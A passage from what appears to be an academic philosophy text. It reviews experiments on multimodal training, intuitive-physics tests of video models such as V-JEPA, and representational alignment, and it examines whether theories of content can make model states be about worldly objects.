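In the other study, Murugaboopathy and colleagues (2025) compared satellite pictures of neighbourhoods with descriptions that a language model wrote from memory. After alignment, the median similarity was about 0.60, although the method selects the directions in which the two sets agree best. Adding the text to the pictures also raised the R² of poverty predictions from about 0.63 to 0.77, so the text contained useful information that the vision model had not extracted from the pictures.

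Ramidi and Scharp's own position, the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, is that embeddings from different languages and kinds of data share a structure. They distinguish it from four further claims:

- The models share more of this structure over time.
- The structure represents the world accurately.
- It is becoming more accurate.
- It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

Each of these claims depends on the hypothesis, but none follows from it. Ramidi and Scharp reject the last and take no position on the others. They explain the shared structure by patterns in how people experience the world, and both the world and human nature could contribute to those patterns.

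One of Ramidi and Scharp's arguments against the last claim comes from John Locke. If you warm one hand, cool the other and then put both in the same water, the water feels cold to the warm hand and hot to the cool one. Much of our vocabulary may likewise describe how things affect us. But this argument weakens Huh and colleagues' hypothesis less than Ramidi and Scharp suggest, because a "shared statistical model of reality" need not describe reality at its most fundamental level.

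### Taking people out of the comparison

Ramidi and Scharp propose several ways to separate structure that any observer would find from structure that reflects human conditions. One is to build a simulated world and generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from it. Researchers would know the world's true structure, so they could check whether separately trained models recover it, and whether they still do when one channel is noisy or missing data.

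Hacking uses the metal grid in a similar way. People drew the grid at full size and then shrank it, so we know that microscopes show its letters correctly. A simulation could test the method in the same way, but its designers would choose which kinds of things it contained. Success would show that training can recover a hidden structure, but not whether the structure shared by real text and photographs comes from people.

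Ramidi and Scharp also suggest comparing models trained on data from different cultures, and comparing models trained on human data with brain recordings from other primates. A study by Cichy and colleagues already provides some evidence of the second kind. People and macaques saw the same 92 pictures, and the pictures that produced similar early signals in human brains partly matched those that produced similar signals in macaque brains. Macaques don't have human language, so language can't explain all of that match. The ultimate test would be a comparison with an intelligence from another planet, since even data from other species reflect the gravity, light and living things of Earth.

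| Comparison | Shared influence it removes | Shared influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data from different cultures | Categories peculiar to one culture | Human senses and needs |
| Human and macaque brains | Language | Similar eyes, and pictures that people chose |
| Text and satellite pictures | A photographer's choice of subject | People's choice of what to measure and where |
| Smell words and chemical features | Human senses, on the chemical side | People's choice of substances and features |

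People choose the items in every row. In a later chapter, Wimsatt warns that robustness analysis has problems when researchers can't separate what they are studying from the tools they use to study it. Complete separation may be impossible here, but removing even one shared influence could settle particular cases. For example, researchers could group garden plants by their DNA and check which of the groups shared by a text model and a vision model also appear in the DNA grouping, as grasses probably would and weeds would not.

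## Experiments that add images to language training

Researchers can give a language model pictures during training and check what changes, instead of comparing two separately trained models. The most useful tests contain only text, so that the model can't get the answer from a picture.

### Three ways to add pictures

CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, which is a form of contrastive pairing. Training can change the states in both encoders, but it rewards only the distinctions that help with matching.

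Another method, late fusion, joins a trained vision encoder to a trained language model through a connecting layer, usually followed by more training on pictures and text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach. If the extra training updates the language model, its states for words can change. Merullo and colleagues trained only the connecting layer, so GPT-J's states for ordinary text did not change.

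In native training, one network learns from text and pictures from the start, so training can change any of its states. The native models of Wu and colleagues use pictures only as context for predicting words. Those in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also learn to predict pictures, by removing noise from an encoded version of each one.

### What a fair comparison needs

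Suppose one model learns from a collection of text, and another learns from the same text plus captioned photographs. If the second answers more questions about dogs correctly, the reason may be the photographs, the extra text in the captions, or the extra training. Ideally, two copies of one network would start with the same settings and receive the same words in the same order, and only one would receive the pictures.

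Pictures could make three kinds of difference:

- **New information.** If captions call every fox in the park a dog, photographs could reveal that there are two kinds of animal.
- **Better use of old information.** A model may have learned from text that dogs are mammals, but fail to use this when someone asks whether a scene with a dog contains any mammals.
- **A change in what a state is about.** A state about the word "dog" might become a state about dogs.

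New information and better use of old information should both affect a model's answers. A change in what a state is about might not affect them, because a state about the word for an animal and a state about the animal itself could lead to the same answers.

### Knowing that a dog is a mammal

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether adding images to training gives a language model new information or helps it use information it already has. They compared seven language models with the vision-language models built from them. Earlier comparisons had given mixed results, though more of them suggested that such training harmed performance on text than that it helped.

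The researchers turned the labels on photographs into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions about them. For example, a description might mention a dog on a surfboard, and the question might be whether the scene contained any mammals. Four other versions of the question replaced "mammals" with something unrelated, such as "fruits". A model had to answer all five correctly, which random guessing would do about 3% of the time.

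Six of the seven vision-language models beat the language models they came from, even though the test contained no pictures. When the researchers left out the descriptions, most of the vision-language models did little better than chance, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

But the models' knowledge of categories had hardly changed. In most pairs, the two models scored about the same on direct questions such as whether a cat is a feline. The researchers also used RSA to compare how the two models in each pair arranged their words, and the correlation was at least 0.95 for every pair. The models differed when the words occurred in a task. In the pair studied most closely, the similarity between the states for "dog" in the description and "mammals" in the question predicted correct answers better in the vision-language model than in the language model.

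Qin and colleagues conclude that vision-language training mainly improved the models' use of what they had already learned. Their design is well suited to testing this, but it can't show that the images caused the improvement. Such training also adds text, often including questions about scenes, and practice with those questions might have helped.

The vision-language model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. The estimated effect of visual similarity was 0.52 (standard error 0.19) for the vision-language model and 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the language model. Only the first was statistically significant. However, the difference between the two estimates is 0.29, and its standard error would be about 0.25 if they were independent, so this is weak evidence that training on images increased the effect.

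### Rating words by sense and movement

The categories in that test are easy to learn from text. Images might matter more for learning what things look or feel like. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales with ratings from thousands of people. Because people also disagree with one another, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other.

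| Type of scale | Example | Comparisons with no detectable gap between model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | How exciting or calming is "flower"? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do people experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do people experience a flower through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

All six successes in the last two rows came from GPT-4. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, while the other two models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, were trained only on text.

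To test whether training on images helped, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings on each scale correlated with ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 most on the scales that correlated strongly with vision, and the strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. It explained 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

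These results fit the idea that images helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and Xu and colleagues accept that they could not isolate the effect of the images. GPT-3.5 also had little room to improve on some of the least visual scales. Its ratings of how exciting words are had a correlation of 0.64 with people's, while two surveys of people had a correlation of only 0.62 with each other. On concreteness, the two surveys had a correlation of 0.93, and GPT-3.5 reached only 0.71 while GPT-4 reached 0.93. Any generally better model might have shown the same pattern, even without training on images.

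The taste results also count against the visual explanation. The gap between model and person on the taste scale shrank from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4, more than on any other scale, although taste has almost no relation to vision. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that does not process images, performed about as well as GPT-4.

Some of the original gap may come from how models express what they have learned, rather than from a lack of information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which models gave substantially better ratings after further training on some of the human ratings. That training might teach a model about smells and movements, but it might also teach it to turn what it has already learned into a number on a scale. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large difference between people and 21 newer models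 in the properties they list for abstract concepts. It also reports features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two of the models, so a model may have relevant information that it doesn't mention.

### Shapes and colours that a sentence implies

Researchers also use experiments from psychology to test multimodal models, which connect text with other kinds of input. Some psychologists think that people understand a sentence partly by simulating what it describes, including features it only implies. An egg in a frying pan probably has a different shape from an egg in a carton, although neither phrase mentions shape. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) tested whether multimodal models were sensitive to such implied features.

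The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to implied size, orientation or volume. Even for colour and shape, their responses could not fully account for people's behaviour in the same task. So these models had some information about what a sentence leaves unsaid, and could use it to match the sentence to a picture. The study can't show how much of that information came from pictures, because a text-only model could not take the same test. Resembling people also doesn't settle what a model's states are about, since a creature quite unlike us could still have states about the world.

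### Training on pictures from the start

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) describe language models as a powerful tool for working out what language and the senses each contribute to concepts. It helps to train the models from scratch and control what goes into them.

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions slightly improved prediction of ordinary web text, but adding captioned pictures made it worse. Tong and colleagues suspect the captions caused the harm, because captions differ from most web text. On a second collection of text, every model with added data did somewhat worse than the text-only model, so the benefit of video may be limited.

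Most of these models also received images through SigLIP 2, a pretrained vision encoder that had learned from captions, so language had already influenced their visual input before training began. But the effect on text was also small when the researchers used raw pixels.

*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports a similar problem with added text in models trained on little data. A text-only model beat a model with pictures by nearly four points on a grammar test. A third model, trained on the same text as the model with pictures but without the pictures, scored an average of 1.85 points lower than that model, so the changes in the text and training procedure probably explain most of the loss. The benefit of the pictures is uncertain, since it ranged from 0.28 to 3.04 points across three training runs and the 95% confidence interval included zero.

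Text seems to help with pictures more than pictures help with text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept the amount of visual data fixed and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. Each increase improved the models' understanding of pictures. Text also made the models better at generating pictures without a written prompt. The text might have taught them something about the visual world, but models with more text also had more training overall.

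### Replacing the pictures with blanks

In their study of native training, Wu and colleagues trained every model on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and gave some of them up to 75 billion more tokens of pictures with accompanying text. Performance on general language tests hardly changed. But models with the added data did better on written questions about mazes and maps, and the advantage grew with model size. The accompanying text and the extra training could have caused some of this advantage.

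Wu, Wu and colleagues dealt with both problems in their next study, *More Than Seeing* (2026). They trained pairs of models at six sizes on the same text in the same order, including all the text that came with the pictures. One model in each pair received the pictures. For the other, they replaced every piece of every picture with the same blank placeholder, which kept the input the same length.

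The pictures made almost no difference to the prediction of ordinary text. The difference in prediction error was never more than about 0.13%, and it averaged 0.006% in favour of the blanks. Average scores on general language tests were also close. On spatial problems described entirely in words, the largest model did better if it had trained with pictures:

| Test | Trained with pictures | Trained with blanks |
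|---|---|---|
| All spatial problems | 44.3% | 39.9% |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Stacking problems with 5–12 blocks | 16.6% | 13.0% |

This comes close to the ideal comparison. Both models had the captions, so captions can't explain the advantage. But web pictures often contain writing, so the model with pictures may still have received some extra language. The advantage also varied with model size. It was 3.6 points in the second-smallest model, about 1.2 points in two larger ones, and absent at one size. Each model was apparently trained only once, so some of this could be chance.

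The design does not directly separate new information from better use of old information, but the pattern of results offers a clue. Over the course of the largest model's training, pictures helped most consistently with locating objects, following routes and planning. These problems state the starting positions and the rules, so the main difficulty is keeping track of what goes where. On physical common sense, where a model has to supply facts that the question leaves out, the average advantage was close to zero. Pictures may therefore have improved how the model organised spatial information more than they added facts about the world. (At the end of training, though, the model with pictures was ahead in all six groups of problems.)

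In the stacking test, the model trained with pictures broke the rules more than twice as often as the other model (882 responses against 427), for example by trying to pick up a block that had another on top. The other model more often produced legal plans that didn't reach the goal, and many of these were too short to do so. A longer plan gives a model more chances to break a rule, so the counts don't show that pictures made the model worse at understanding blocks.

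### A second input surface

Dretske required a single state that several signals can each trigger, and a model trained on text and pictures from the start could have one that both trigger. Tong and colleagues studied a model that divides its work among many small subnetworks, called experts, and found that text and pictures shared some of them. Most experts in the early layers handled text, while later layers had more that handled both. This doesn't show that text and pictures share a state, because one expert can process them in different ways.

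The distality problem would remain even if the state were fully shared, because pictures only give the model a second proximal signal. The state could be about dogs, or about "these pixel patterns or that word". *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) repeats a comparison between adding images and moving from reading to watching television, and calls the change a rather superficial form of embodiment.

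Dretske would appeal to the state's function. But the models in *More Than Seeing* were trained only to predict words, and pictures mattered only as clues to those words. Suppose such a model is trained on photographs from the park where caption writers call the fox a dog. The photographs add information, because the fox and a dog look different, but training still rewards the model for predicting "dog" when shown the fox. That prediction is a mistake if the state's function is to detect dogs, but not if its function is to predict captions.

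The pictures fit both functions, so they are not enough to give a model states about dogs. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the history of a model's words can connect them to the animals. If so, the words can refer to dogs without any pictures. For the model to have states about dogs, the difference between a fox and a dog would have to affect how well it does its task. If it had to keep foxes away from hens, for example, it would fail by treating a fox as a dog, whatever the captions called the fox.

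## Experiments that train models to predict video

Keeping track of objects that are out of view is useful even to a model whose only task is to predict video. Suppose a fox runs behind a shed and comes out on the other side a second later. No pixel shows the fox while it is behind the shed, but a model that then predicts an empty lawn will be wrong. Training on still photographs does little to make a model represent the fox as something that lasts.

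### Predicting pixels and predicting embeddings

Some video models predict pixels. VideoMAE and VideoMAEv2 fill in hidden parts of a clip. Video generators produce new frames, often by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, predicts embeddings instead. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first version, which learns as follows:

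1. Software hides large blocks of a clip, usually covering the same region in every frame.
2. An encoder processes the parts that remain.
3. A second encoder, whose settings are a running average of the first one's, processes the complete clip.
4. A predictor uses the first encoder's output to predict the second encoder's embeddings of the hidden blocks. Training reduces the error.

A model trained to predict the pixels of a video has to predict every detail, including each leaf on a lawn. V-JEPA's encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, which might make it easier for the model to learn about things like foxes.

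However, neither method strictly requires a memory of the fox. V-JEPA processes all the frames of a clip of about three seconds together, so the input still includes the frames that show the fox before it disappeared. A hidden block also usually covers the same region throughout the clip, so the predictor can often fill it in from what surrounds it at the same moment.

### Measuring surprise

Psychologists test what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible events. If infants look longer when a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, they probably expected it to come out. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method for V-JEPA. They gave the model the start of a clip, had it predict the embedding of the following frames, and measured

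surprise = Σ |predicted embedding − actual embedding|,

adding up the differences over all the entries. They repeated this along the whole video and took the average. For each pair of videos, the one with the higher average counted as the model's choice of the impossible one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The experiments used three test sets. IntPhys uses simple computer-generated scenes to test models on the principles that objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously. GRASP is also computer-generated and adds tests of properties such as gravity and collisions. InfLevel-lab uses real footage. V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of the IntPhys pairs, 66% of the GRASP pairs and 62% of the InfLevel-lab pairs, without training on these tests.

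VideoMAEv2 did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that can process video, but they were tested differently. They had to compare the two videos and identify the impossible one in words.

Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA model and compared them with 20 untrained networks. This comparison matters because a flaw in a test can reveal the answer.

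| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, persistence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP, persistence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP, support from below | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| InfLevel-lab, persistence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training made no significant difference on GRASP's tests of colour, solidity and collisions, or on InfLevel-lab's tests of gravity and solidity. However, the InfLevel-lab tests depend on an earlier clip that V-JEPA could not retain.

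The differences in surprise were small. In the IntPhys pairs that test persistence, surprise was on average 0.0078 higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, while surprise for a typical video was about 0.56. Such a small difference is useful only when the two videos are otherwise almost identical. When the researchers scored videos one at a time, using the highest surprise in each, V-JEPA's error rate for continuous motion behind a screen was 44%, compared with 47% for people.

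### Harder tests

The original IntPhys scenes are plain. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more realistic version with shadows, detailed backgrounds and moving cameras. In every scene, something blocks the view at some point. The table gives each model's best run.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
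| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

Nvidia's Cosmos model predicts a compressed code that software can turn back into video frames. Its score on the original test suggests that a model can do well on that test without V-JEPA's method. The language models in these studies are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

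Garrido and colleagues suggested training a model on video like what infants see. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, using 472 hours of video from cameras worn on three young children's heads. Their V-JEPA model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for a V-JEPA 2 model trained on over a million hours of video. Su and colleagues think models may also need data about movement and action, since children can compare what they do with what they see.

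The scores also depend on details of the method. Garrido and colleagues gave each model whichever number of frames produced the best result. *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested the original V-JEPA on GRASP with its own version of the surprise measure and reported 50.7%, not 66%. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), Xie and Alanwar got either 84.2% or 70.0% on IntPhys from the same V-JEPA 2 model, depending on how they combined its errors.

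### What a model keeps of a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar also tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 tracks hidden objects. They made pairs of clips in which a ball crosses a patterned background and then either continues or vanishes. From the point where the two clips differ, they hid the ball's path from the model and had the predictor fill it in. Then they checked whether the prediction was closer to the embedding of the clip where the ball continues or the one where it vanishes.

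| What was hidden | Predictions closer to the clip with the ball |
|---|---|
| Moving ball, first time step | 92% |
| Moving ball, 0.27 seconds later | 0% |
| Stationary ball, average from 0.53 seconds on | 41% |
| Ball in a closed, moving box, after 0.53 seconds | 5% |

These results are for the middle-sized V-JEPA 2 model, which scored 84.2% on IntPhys. Copying the last view of the stationary ball would have given 97–98%.

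A simple classifier could tell from the encoder's states, with at least 91% accuracy for 3.5 seconds, whether a closed box contained the ball, so this information was available to the predictor. The prediction also contained a trace of the ball, but it was usually too weak to bring the prediction closer to the clip with the ball.

V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of each frame, but Xie and Alanwar's main test left most of the frame visible. When they also hid 90% of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept track of the hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds, although the smaller and larger models still lost it almost at once. They hypothesize that the middle-sized model uses earlier frames only when it can't fill a gap from what surrounds it.

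They then gave the predictor a short period of extra training on computer-generated scenes and tested it on IntPhys again.

| Extra training | IntPhys score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Balls going into boxes | 93.3% |
| Moving objects, with no training on hidden contents | 94.3% |
| Objects that never move | 93.8% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% |

In the last kind of scene, only the background persists from one frame to the next, so the model could not have learned from the objects that things persist. Its IntPhys score still rose by 4.5 points. A higher score therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned that objects persist.

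The hidden-ball test has a similar weakness. When the ball was stationary, training on the jumping objects also made the predictor favour the clip with the ball in at least 88% of cases. Xie and Alanwar accept that, in scenes like these, their test can't distinguish learned persistence from copying or familiarity with the graphics style.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, give another reason to be careful when interpreting surprise. In their rendered scenes, a ball falls towards either a solid platform, where it should stop, or a gap, which it should fall through. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, with or without a platform beneath it. Its surprise depended on the ball's path, not on whether the event was possible. The study is small and covers one kind of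 scene, but it tests a case that a benchmark's average score could hide.

### Physics in generated videos

Video generators offer a different kind of evidence, because people can watch what they predict. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test in which a generator continues a video of a real physical experiment and researchers compare the result with what happened. The paper concluded that models may be able to learn some physical principles by observation alone, but that major challenges remain. The test's rankings may not be very reliable, because when Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) revised 57.6% of its samples in *Physics-IQ Verified*, the order of six generators changed moderately (a rank correlation of 0.46).

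Kang and colleagues tested whether generators can apply what they learn to cases outside their training range. They used a two-dimensional simulation that let them control features such as an object's size and starting speed. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models still failed on cases outside the training range and instead imitated the nearest training example. For instance, if every ball in training moved at 1–2 metres per second, such a model might slow a ball moving at 3 metres per second down to 2. A model that had learned that balls keep their speed would keep the ball at 3.

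Esmati and colleagues studied the internal states of three video generators as they processed real test videos. A simple classifier trained on the best generator's states told possible from impossible videos with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. Classifiers trained on the generators' compressed input did no better than chance, so the generators had made the information easier to read. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, which makes this an easier test than measuring surprise. The test also measures only what information the states contain, and a generator with this information may still produce impossible videos.

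More recent tests examine what video models generate when the camera turns away from a scene and then back. In one example from *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, so the cat should be on the bed when the camera turns back. Lu and colleagues tested 23 generators on 9,600 videos and found that things tended to reappear in the state they were in when they left the view. Size did not help in the family of generators they highlight, where a model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.62 for the state of returning things and one with 1.3 billion scored 0.66. *World Observer* (2026) describes the same failure and another, in which an object that should leave the view stays in the same place in the frame as the camera turns.

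Xie and Alanwar found something similar after training V-JEPA 2's predictor on ordinary video in which parts were hidden from some point on. After 0.8 seconds, 77% of its predictions placed a moving ball where it had last been visible. A model can therefore learn that hidden objects still exist without learning that they keep moving.

### How video models align with text

Levine thought learning from video was harder than learning from text because people have already done much of the thinking behind the text. But video models can arrange clips in much the same way as language models arrange descriptions of them. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, using 121 vision and language models and 1,024 short videos with ten captions each.

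With one frame and one caption per video, the best score was about 0.21. Averaging an image model's embeddings over eight frames raised it to 0.22, and VideoMAEv2 scored higher. Going from one caption to ten helped more, raising scores by an average of 60%.

Zhu and colleagues summarised the pattern with a formula:

score = S − C₁/f^α − C₂/c^β

Here f is the number of frames and c is the number of captions. S is the score that the two models would approach with unlimited frames and captions, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. For VideoMAEv2, S is 0.41, C₁ is 0.15, C₂ is 0.13, α is 0.75 and β is 1.30. The table shows what the fitted formulas give for VideoMAEv2 and the image model DINOv2.

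| Vision model | One caption | Ten captions |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| DINOv2, 16 frames | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| VideoMAEv2, 16 frames | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Much of the low agreement in earlier studies may therefore have come from giving the models too little to compare. But the fitted limits are still far below 1, and a set of 1,024 videos mainly tests agreement about broad groups of things.

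The models agreed less about time. In one test, simple animations showed one coloured shape appearing before or after another. For a caption like "a red circle appears after a blue circle", the language models' nearest neighbour was usually the caption with the colours swapped, which describes the opposite order, rather than "a blue circle appears before a red circle", which means the same thing. With real videos, putting the events in the captions in the wrong order lowered the scores only slightly, although the drop was larger for the better-aligned video models.

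High alignment with text also doesn't imply that a model can track hidden things. VideoMAEv2 had the highest alignment with text but barely beat untrained networks on Garrido and colleagues' tests. A clip of someone throwing a ball can have the right neighbours because it contains a person, a ball and a throwing motion, even if the model has no state for the ball once it goes behind a tree.

### Predictions that a robot can check

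V-JEPA is trained only on video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version that also uses actions. It combines the trained encoder, kept fixed, with a new predictor. The predictor was trained on a small amount of robot video to predict the embedding of the next frame from earlier frames and the robot's action.

A robot arm can use this predictor to plan:

1. The encoder processes the camera's current view and a picture of the goal.
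2. The predictor estimates the embedding that each of many possible sequences of actions would lead to.
3. The arm carries out the first action of the sequence whose result is closest to the goal.
4. The camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

*V-JEPA 2* reports that this kind of planning works without further training for the particular task. Planning tests the model's predictions in a way that surprise scores don't, because a bad prediction can make the arm miss a cup. For the arm to succeed, the predicted changes have to match what happens when it moves, at least closely enough for the task.

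Hristov and colleagues tested whether three other models of this kind use the action they receive. They kept the outcome on the screen the same but gave the models a reversed action, and the prediction error rose in all three. Changing the colours also raised the error, even though everything in the simulated scene moved as before.

*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that predicting only the next frame has a drawback. A picture of a ball in mid-air can look the same whether the ball is rising or falling, so the embedding of a single frame can't contain the ball's velocity. A predictor that receives several earlier frames can still work out the velocity, but a target made from one frame doesn't directly reward it for doing so. The paper's remedy is to separate position from motion, which also improved planning.

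Other successors change what the model has to predict. *Orca* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2.1, which represents detail and interactions better, and Causal-JEPA, which hides whole objects instead of arbitrary blocks. The video generator Genie learns its own codes for actions from video. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that these codes have consistent effects, so a person can use them to explore a generated scene. Genie's predictions, unlike those for the robot arm, never have to match the result of a real movement.

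The robot results still don't settle what V-JEPA 2's states are about. The planner measures success by the distance between the embeddings of two camera pictures. If someone held a photograph of the finished task in front of the camera, that distance could be small enough to register as success while the cup was still in the wrong place. We would call that a mistake because we care about the cup. Whether it is a mistake given the model's function depends on whether that function is to move cups or to match pictures, and we need a theory of content to determine which.

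### Hidden objects and constancy

Tracking a hidden fox looks like an extreme case of perceptual constancy, the basis of Schulte's account of distal content, because the input from the fox disappears while the fox stays the same. If a model's state persisted while the fox was hidden, it could not be about the fox's pattern in the current frame, since there would be no such pattern. This involves only one channel, so it would not require agreement between different kinds of data.

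The content of the model's state could still be a pattern of pixels over time. "A fox-shaped patch recently disappeared at the edge of a shed-shaped patch" describes only pixels, and it remains true while the fox is hidden. Balthazar raised the same problem for the white surface, whose proximal counterpart is "the brightest region". The problem is especially serious for V-JEPA because the earlier frames are still in its input. When the encoder represents what is in a box, it may be doing something closer to looking back at those frames than to remembering them.

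Current models also show only a limited form of this constancy. V-JEPA 2's predictor usually loses track of a moving ball within a fraction of a second, and video generators tend to freeze objects that leave the view. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) looked for a separate state for each object in several video models, but found that information about an object's direction of motion was spread across many parts of the frame. The models may still have states about objects, but this spread makes them harder to identify.

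In one sense, a model can pass these tests only by learning regularities in pixels, because its training contains nothing else. Which regularities it learns matters more. The rule "moving patches usually keep moving" would be enough for many test videos. A rule that also worked for new speeds, long gaps and moving boxes would have to match the behaviour of objects much more closely. The results so far suggest that models have learned only parts of such a rule.

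Even a perfect score would leave the distality problem open, because surprise measures how far a prediction differs from the video, not from the scene. Suppose someone behind the shed swaps the fox for an identical one, which then runs out on time. A state about the original fox would be mistaken, but surprise would stay low because the video would still match the prediction. If the fox instead lies down behind the shed, a state that represents it as there would be correct, but surprise would rise when no fox appears.

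## What theories of content say about these models

Whether a robot's planner makes a mistake when it accepts a photograph of the finished task depends on what its states are about, and theories of content give different answers. They also give different answers for different kinds of model. Three systems cover most of the range:

- a text-only language model, which learns to predict tokens and may then receive further training on people's judgements of its answers;
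- an image-text model such as CLIP;
- an action-conditioned video model, such as the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of a robot arm's movements.

### Causal and informational theories

In informational theories, a state's content is determined by how its probability depends on its causes. The states of all three systems carry information about dogs or cups, but only through tokens, pixels or the commands sent to the arm. Roche and Sober's calculation therefore applies to all three systems, and it shows that a dog can't make a state more probable than the most favourable input does.

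Agreement between models could help determine what a state means only by ruling out some candidate contents, and Landau and Keren explain why it doesn't rule out the troublesome ones. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers a model's dog state. An alignment measure records how similar the model's state for that picture is to its states for other pictures, and compares this record with another model's. The similarities for the badly lit horse are recorded like those for any other picture, with nothing to mark the dog state as an error. So we can't determine from this record whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse".

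Landau and Keren see a practical sign of this problem in Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger networks can seem more alike by accident. But accidental similarity is a different problem, because shuffling the captions corrects for it. Shuffling would not stop horses in poor light from looking like dogs.

It is hard to think of a result that would change what a purely informational theory implies about these models. Showing that a state responds to dogs and never to horses or foxes would narrow its content, but the state would still depend at least as closely on pixels as on dogs. Landau and Keren suggest asking what a state does for the system and which other parts use it.

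### Functions from learning and feedback

The theory they recommend comes from Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. It gives content to states that help a system perform its "task functions". An outcome is a task function if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, from a range of starting points or inputs.
2. The system's history explains why it produces the outcome. The explanation can be natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival, or deliberate design.

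Shea describes a simple device that would qualify. It rolls along a line towards a target position, which changes at random until the device reaches a power source and recharges. The target then stays fixed. Reaching the power source is now a function the device has acquired through its own history. If noise in its position register later makes the device stop short, the register has misrepresented where the device is.

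Shea deals with the distality problem by asking which correlation most directly explains the system's success. When a fly passes a frog, a cell fires and the frog's tongue shoots out. The cell's firing may depend more closely on the pattern of light on the retina than on the fly. But the task is to catch flies, and the cell's correlation with flies explains the catch directly. Its correlation with the retinal pattern explains the catch only if we add that such patterns usually come from flies. So the cell's state is about the fly, though Shea accepts that the content may be indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object".

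The same rule seems to give the opposite result for a language model that has learned only to predict tokens. Training reinforced correct predictions, and a state's correlation with the next token explains those predictions directly. The state's correlation with dogs explains them only if we add that dogs lead people to write certain words. CLIP is similar, because its training reinforced matching pictures with captions.

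Engineers designed the whole robot arm system to move objects, so moving a cup is one of its task functions. But Shea sets design aside when explaining where content originally comes from, because a designed function depends on what the designers intended. V-JEPA 2's predictor learned from recorded video, and the arm's successes and failures do not change it. If they did, moving cups could become a learned function, and a state that led the arm to miss a cup could be mistaken regardless of the designers' intentions.

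On this theory, having several channels helps if they feed into the same system. Shea notes that responses to light and to sound can both track a distal property, such as distance. But a match between two separate models does not give either model a function.

### Rewarding true answers

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the most detailed case that the states of text-only models can be about the world. It extends Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how a computer's symbols could mean anything apart from what people read into them, to the lists of numbers inside a neural network. On its account, a state that refers to something in the world must carry information about that thing, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

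They think text-only models meet the first condition fairly easily, since people can also think about things they know only through other people's words, such as enriched uranium.

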